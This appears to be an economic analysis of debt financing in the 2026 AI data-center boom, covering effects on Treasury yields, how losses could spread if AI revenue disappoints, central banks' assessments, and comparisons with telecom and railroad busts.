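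In August, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blamed government deficits for higher yields in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* He compared how much each part of the US economy saved and borrowed. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, nonfinancial companies borrowed more than they saved. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers, while the government borrowed heavily. This is good evidence that AI had not used up the country's savings. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on the market for long-term debt, because companies can be net savers as a group while a few of them sell large amounts of 30-year debt.

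AI shares plunged in November on fears of stricter rules for data centers, which allowed a second test of whether AI construction had been driving up long-term yields. If it had, the prospect of less construction should have lowered them, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found essentially no effect. The test covers only a few days, and hyperscalers had just sold $67 billion of bonds, which may have kept yields up. The Democrats' election victory may also have changed what investors expected from the budget.

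Evidence from abroad also suggests that AI debt is not the main cause of rising yields. Long-term government yields were also rising in Europe and Japan, where hyperscalers had sold far less debt. In December Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, attributed the rise in the euro area since 2024 largely to global forces, including investors' demand for more compensation for risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Lane links rise in long-term euro yields to global forces*.

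In a note quoted by Pound Sterling Live, Goldman's trading desk called rates "increasingly a supply problem" because large deficits coincided with more than $1 trillion a year of AI spending. But ING's estimate suggests that AI debt has so far added little to the pressure from deficits.

### Who pays for higher Treasury yields?

Even a 5-basis-point rise in yields would eventually cost the government up to $20 billion more a year in interest, because it owes about $40 trillion. It already pays roughly $1 trillion a year. Unless it raised taxes or cut spending, it would have to borrow the extra money, which could push yields up further. A household with a $400,000 mortgage would pay about $200 more a year if its rate rose by the same amount.

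The AI companies also pay more when Treasury yields rise, because lenders price new bonds at the Treasury yield plus a spread. With a spread of 145 basis points, a hyperscaler would have paid about 6.8% at the October 7 peak and 6.4% on October 30. On $25 billion of bonds, the difference is about $110 million a year.

ING estimates that the companies' own borrowing causes only a small part of this extra cost. Most of it comes from inflation and deficits, which the companies can't control. If yields rise because investors expect AI to be very productive, the companies at least have a chance of earning more to cover the interest, but a rise caused by the deficit brings no such benefit.

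Lower Treasury yields would reduce the hyperscalers' borrowing costs but might also drive away some buyers. Brill notes that investment-grade yields were higher in November than they had been for about 80% of the past decade, which attracted investors who care more about total yield than about the spread over Treasuries. If Treasury yields fall, these investors will need a wider spread to earn the same total yield, so the hyperscalers' borrowing costs may fall by less than Treasury yields do.

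## If AI revenue disappoints, how far could the losses spread?

Lenders could lose money on AI even if it keeps improving and winning customers. They need the revenue to arrive on time, and businesses may take longer than expected to change how they work. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that people often save 20% to 50% of their time on particular tasks with AI, while estimates of the long-run gain in economy-wide productivity growth tend to be below 1%. If the larger savings come late, customers will probably be slow to pay for more computing.

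The damage from a revenue shortfall would depend on who held the debt and whether a stronger company stepped in. A neocloud that relies on a few large customers is the most likely place for trouble to start.

### From a cut contract to a sale of used chips

Suppose an AI developer expects its revenue to double, but it grows by only 25%. The developer has rented more computing than it can sell, so it tries to cut its contracts. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from CoreWeave's filed contracts that whether a customer must pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing. A customer will probably put up with a late delivery when computing is scarce, but one that has rented too much has a reason to use the delay to get out of its contract.

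The trouble could end here if the neocloud finds another tenant. If the developer lost its sales to a rival, the rival will need more computing and may rent the same chips. A shortfall across the industry is more dangerous, because every neocloud then looks for new tenants at once and rents fall.

The neocloud still owes its lenders the same installments. It can pay them for a while from savings, a share sale or help from Nvidia, and the lenders may agree to wait if the chips would sell for little. Waiting is risky, though, because the chips keep losing value.

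Suppose the lenders lose patience after two years. The neocloud bought $10 billion of chips with a $7 billion secured loan, $2 billion from unsecured bonds and $1 billion of its own money. It has repaid two fifths of the secured loan and still owes $4.2 billion on it. If it has no other assets, how much its creditors and owners get back depends on the resale price of the chips.

| Resale value of the chips | Secured lenders receive | Bondholders receive |
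|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $4.2 billion (100%) | $1.8 billion (90%) |
| $4 billion | $4 billion (95%) | Nothing |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion (60%) | Nothing |

The secured lenders recover everything if the chips sell for at least 42% of their original price. If the neocloud had repaid nothing in those two years, the chips would have to sell for 70%. Fast repayment therefore protects lenders as much as a small loan does. In early December, Cape Fear Advisors found that the equipment loans that borrowers had guaranteed ran for only 4.5 to 4.75 years. Where the loan terms specified the order of losses, the borrower's own cash took the first loss.

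Loans for buildings depend more on the lease. A hyperscaler that has signed for 15 years owes rent even if the chips inside are worthless. The investment firms Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone emphasize such contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Moody's was more concerned about construction delays and loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. A developer with a five-year loan and a 15-year lease usually needs a new lender after five years, and may not find one on the same terms even with a good tenant. *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* (Asthana, 2026) adds that competition to finance data centers is testing lenders' protections, and that assumptions about refinancing in Asia are unproven.

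### How a few defaults could slow construction

One neocloud's default can make borrowing harder for the others. Lenders who expected used chips to fetch $6 billion and got $2.5 billion will lend less against new ones. A neocloud with $3 billion of its own money can buy $10 billion of chips if lenders advance 70% of the cost, but only $6 billion if they advance 50%. Its chip orders would then fall by 40%, even if it had lost no customers.

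Projects without firm financing would stop first. Cape Fear Advisors' December list included ZanKore, a company seeking a $3.1 billion loan that depended on an Nvidia contract for unsold capacity, and the two sides had not agreed on final terms. Fermi's Project Matador depended on a non-binding letter of intent, and Fermi was already paying 12.3% to 16.9% on loans secured by turbines and other equipment. Stopping early can limit losses for lenders who have barely begun to finance a data center, but suppliers lose the whole order.

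This would hurt Nvidia quickly. Companies other than hyperscalers bought about $40 billion of its data center products in the July quarter, so a 40% drop in their orders would cost Nvidia $16 billion a quarter, or 18% of its data center revenue. At the same time, some neoclouds' landlords and lenders would ask Nvidia to honor its guarantees.

Shareholders could lose far more than lenders. If CoreWeave's lenders recovered only 20% of the $46.9 billion it owed in September, they would lose about $37.5 billion. Alphabet's shareholders lost more than ten times that on October 29. A fall in share prices doesn't make anyone default unless they borrowed against the shares. But households may spend less when their shares lose value, and companies that planned to raise money by selling shares may have to cancel projects or borrow instead.

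The hyperscalers are the strongest barrier to a wider collapse. They have enough cash to buy chips at a discount or take over unfinished data centers, and they will keep paying developers and suppliers for years under existing leases and purchase contracts. The Fed noted in its November report that large technology companies may absorb the losses of weaker ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The hyperscalers' exposure is therefore larger than their balance sheets suggest. A neocloud's lenders may be repaid in full because Meta's or Google's shareholders bear the loss.

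This barrier would weaken if the hyperscalers concluded that they had overbuilt too. Capital expenditure by the five largest was expected to reach $777 billion in 2026, about 2.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Cutting that by a third would remove spending worth about 0.8% of GDP. American output would fall by less at first, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and some of the data centers are abroad. But builders, electrical suppliers and their workers would still lose income, and some would struggle to pay debts unrelated to AI.

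### Losses on bonds that never default

In a serious AI slump, lenders could easily lose more from wider spreads than from defaults, because wider spreads affect far more bonds.

The Fed counted more than $1.1 trillion of publicly issued AI debt in October. Suppose borrowers default on a tenth of it and lenders lose 60% of that money, while spreads on the rest widen by one percentage point. With an average duration of eight, the price of the surviving bonds falls by about 8%:

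- loss from defaults: $110 billion × 0.60 = $66 billion
- loss from wider spreads: $990 billion × 0.08 ≈ $79 billion

Spreads on other companies' bonds would probably widen too. If they widened by half a percentage point, holders would lose $35 billion for every $1 trillion of those bonds with a duration of seven. The American investment-grade market is worth several trillion dollars. A pension fund that had avoided AI debt could therefore lose money even if none of its bonds defaulted.

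Some holders would have to sell before maturity and take the loss from wider spreads. A mutual fund must raise cash when savers withdraw, and a hedge fund that bought bonds with borrowed money may have to sell when its lender asks for more collateral. Their sales push prices down further, which can force others to sell. In December 2025 the Bank of England described how banks and other investors can cause such fire sales by reducing risk at the same time, which can widen spreads and raise borrowing costs for British households and companies.

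Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks the current boom has safer lenders than earlier booms did. In a paper for an ECB forum, Slok (2026) argued that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much more of the money this time, and that they don't face the sudden withdrawals that can bring down a bank. He cited research showing that insurers tend to steady prices in downturns. In his example, a data center that lasts 20 years is a better match for a pension fund's 20-year obligations than for bank deposits that savers can withdraw overnight.

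Slok's argument is strong for a hyperscaler's 30-year bond and for a building with a long lease. It is weaker for equipment, which makes up three quarters of a new data center's cost and won't last 20 years. Not all the lenders are so patient, either. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found the riskier portions of data center debt in high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses). Yicai reports that some of these funds were already limiting withdrawals in the autumn, and more money was leaving than coming in. The limits prevent a fire sale of the funds' loans, but investors who can't withdraw the cash they need may sell other assets.

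Falling Treasury yields could offset wider spreads, as they did in October 2026. That might not happen again, because high energy prices had pushed up inflation and central banks were raising interest rates. A hedge fund that owns company bonds and has bet against Treasuries would lose from wider spreads whether or not Treasury yields fell.

### What central banks and the IMF concluded

Central banks generally expected banks to cope. The Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose entities, private credit vehicles and utilities. Exposure is the amount at risk in principle, and much of this is owed by companies that are very unlikely to default. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of the total and the banks failed to recover 60% of that, the losses would be about $60 billion,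 less than half of what the six largest US banks earn in a good year.

The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, with capital near record levels. It also noted that banks still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, such as older bonds that pay less than new ones. An AI slump that came with rising Treasury yields would therefore hurt banks through both their AI exposures and their fixed-rate assets. EconoTimes reports that the Fed's annual stress test covers the large banks' exposures, but a bank can pass and still lend less afterwards to protect its capital.

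The European Central Bank reached a similar view of its own banks in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November. It wrote that they were not materially exposed to a fall in AI-related asset prices and had ample cash and capital. Its concern was their close links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders. For example, a bank may lend to a private credit fund that lends to a neocloud. The bank has not lent to the neocloud directly, but it can lose money if enough of the fund's borrowers default.

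In May, the ECB simulated a severe shock to global private credit and found that direct losses for the eurozone's financial sector would be limited, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB added that the danger would grow if investors' exposure rose quickly and AI then earned less than expected. Indirect losses, from funds selling other assets to raise cash, are harder to simulate.

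The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, put more weight on the links between companies. On November 26 the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to reach others. A company can be another's investor, supplier and customer at once, so the other's failure can hurt it in three ways. If Nvidia owns shares in a neocloud, has guaranteed its rent and sells it chips, the neocloud's default reduces the value of Nvidia's stake, triggers the guarantee and ends the chip orders.

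The committee nevertheless concluded that the UK financial system had been resilient. Its evidence included a small episode in which hedge funds cut their borrowed positions, which helped push up French government bond yields but had a limited effect on British government bonds. This is good evidence about those markets in that episode, but weaker evidence about private loans to data centers, which trade so rarely that their prices may not react until a borrower is already in trouble.

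Michael Barr of the Fed warned that this lack of information could make a selloff worse. If investors know that some private credit funds hold bad data center loans but can't tell which, many will withdraw from all of them. Better disclosure could keep investors from leaving the funds that don't hold bad loans, though it wouldn't prevent the losses at those that do.

Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's monetary and capital markets department, said at the ECB's Sintra forum in the summer that he was most worried that both AI borrowers and their investors had borrowed heavily, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. If a hedge fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money, a 5% fall in price wipes out half of that $10 million, even if the borrower is sound. The Fed's figures support Adrian's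 concern. Hedge fund leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013, though a small number of funds accounted for most of it.

The IMF's stress test assesses whether banks could survive the losses that reach them. It is less informative about how far hedge funds and private credit funds would cut their lending before then.

Officials had become more worried over the year. In January Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reported that in August John Williams, president of the New York Fed, still wasn't very worried about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were doing it. In the Fed's survey in September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 in the spring.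 The sample is small, and some contacts meant share prices or AI-powered cyberattacks instead of debt.

Central banks were still working out how an AI bust would unfold. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said in November that staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. The Bank of England was running an exploratory scenario for private markets and planned to publish an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter, EconoTimes reports. Their confidence in the banks therefore rested more on high capital, general stress tests and the mild shocks of 2026 than on a completed simulation of an AI bust.

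Central banks and governments might also have less power to soften a crash. ECB economists warned in a blog post that a crash in AI shares would hurt the eurozone immediately, and that the level of interest rates could make it much harder for the central bank to limit the damage, according to Central Banking's *Europe’s stability at risk if AI bubble bursts*. The Bank of England said that governments' growing debts reduce their capacity to respond to future shocks, for instance by spending more in a recession.

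### Telecoms around 2000 and railroads in the 19th century

The Fed compared the data center boom with the expansion of American telecom networks that began in the 1990s. Railroads are the other common comparison. Both industries built infrastructure that people used for decades, but many of their original investors lost a lot of money.

| | AI in 2026 | US telecoms around 2000 | US railroads, 19th century |
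|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment at its highest | About 2.4% of GDP for five companies, and still rising | About 1.2% of GDP | Up to about 6% of GDP by some estimates |
| Funding | Mostly operating cash at hyperscalers, mostly debt at neoclouds | Largely debt | Roughly half bonds and half shares by 1890 |
| Defaults | Few so far | Dozens of companies, including WorldCom and Global Crossing | 89 of 364 railroads after the panic of 1873, and about a quarter of all track in receivership by 1894 |
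| Recoveries | Not yet known | Reportedly little over 20% by 2002 | Often new bonds or shares worth less than the old debt |

The investment figures are rough. The AI figure includes some spending outside the United States, and historians had to reconstruct GDP for the railroad era. The Fed, using its own measure, thought the pace of AI investment might soon exceed that of the telecom cycle, but by the simple ratios in the table, AI investment appears to have done so already. In August, Slok estimated that the data center boom was less than half the size of the housing boom before 2008, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP.

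Telecom companies spent more than $500 billion in the five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to competition. Many were young and borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable long before they had enough customers to pay for it. When traffic grew more slowly than they had expected, they cut prices to win business from one another, ran short of cash and could not borrow more. Equipment makers then lost orders, as well as money they had lent to customers. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised customers about $8 billion of financing.

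Like those telecom companies, CoreWeave and other neoclouds borrow heavily to buy equipment that has not yet earned back its cost, and their main supplier helps to finance them. Some telecom companies also sold network capacity to one another, which made demand look stronger than it was. The ECB has a similar worry about AI, where suppliers' investments in their customers make it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without that money.

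The comparison with telecom fails for the largest borrowers. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta produced about $481 billion of operating cash in the year to September 2026, most of it from businesses that people would still use if AI disappointed. Few telecom borrowers had a comparable source of cash. Because of their strong cash flow, hyperscalers also needed less debt until 2026 than telecom companies had needed for a similar level of investment. A recovery of little over 20% is therefore plausible for the unsecured bonds of a failed neocloud, but it is a poor guide for Alphabet's bonds.

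It may also be too low for telecom lenders who could wait. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, less than a month after disclosing a major accounting fraud, and its bondholders received roughly 36 cents on the dollar when the company emerged in 2004. The fraud means its case isn't typical. But fiber lasts for decades, so a buyer in 2004 could reasonably expect to use cable from 2000 for many more years.

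Jay Cooke & Company, one of the leading banks in the US, failed in September 1873 after it had put too much money into the Northern Pacific railroad and couldn't sell enough of the railroad's bonds. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from other banks, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. Banks today are much more heavily regulated, have deposit insurance, and pass most hyperscaler bonds on to investors who can hold them for years. A private credit fund is more like Jay Cooke if it has promised to finance a data center and depends on credit from banks to do it.

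Railroads usually kept running after they defaulted, under court-appointed managers called receivers. Creditors often exchanged their old bonds for shares or for new bonds with lower interest payments, which gave them a chance to benefit when traffic recovered. Lenders to a data center can also wait for demand to recover if they hold the building and its power connection, which could be valuable to the next tenant. Chips lose their value much sooner than a railroad does. If demand takes six years to recover, a neocloud's creditors will own six-year-old chips that may cost more to run than they earn.

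Because AI chips have a short life, lenders would lose more in a default, but a glut could end sooner. After the telecom bust, unused fiber held down prices for years because it didn't wear out. If companies stopped ordering AI chips, much of the surplus would be obsolete within about five years, and the surviving data center owners could raise their prices or start buying again. Lenders who had already sold the chips they seized wouldn't benefit from that recovery.
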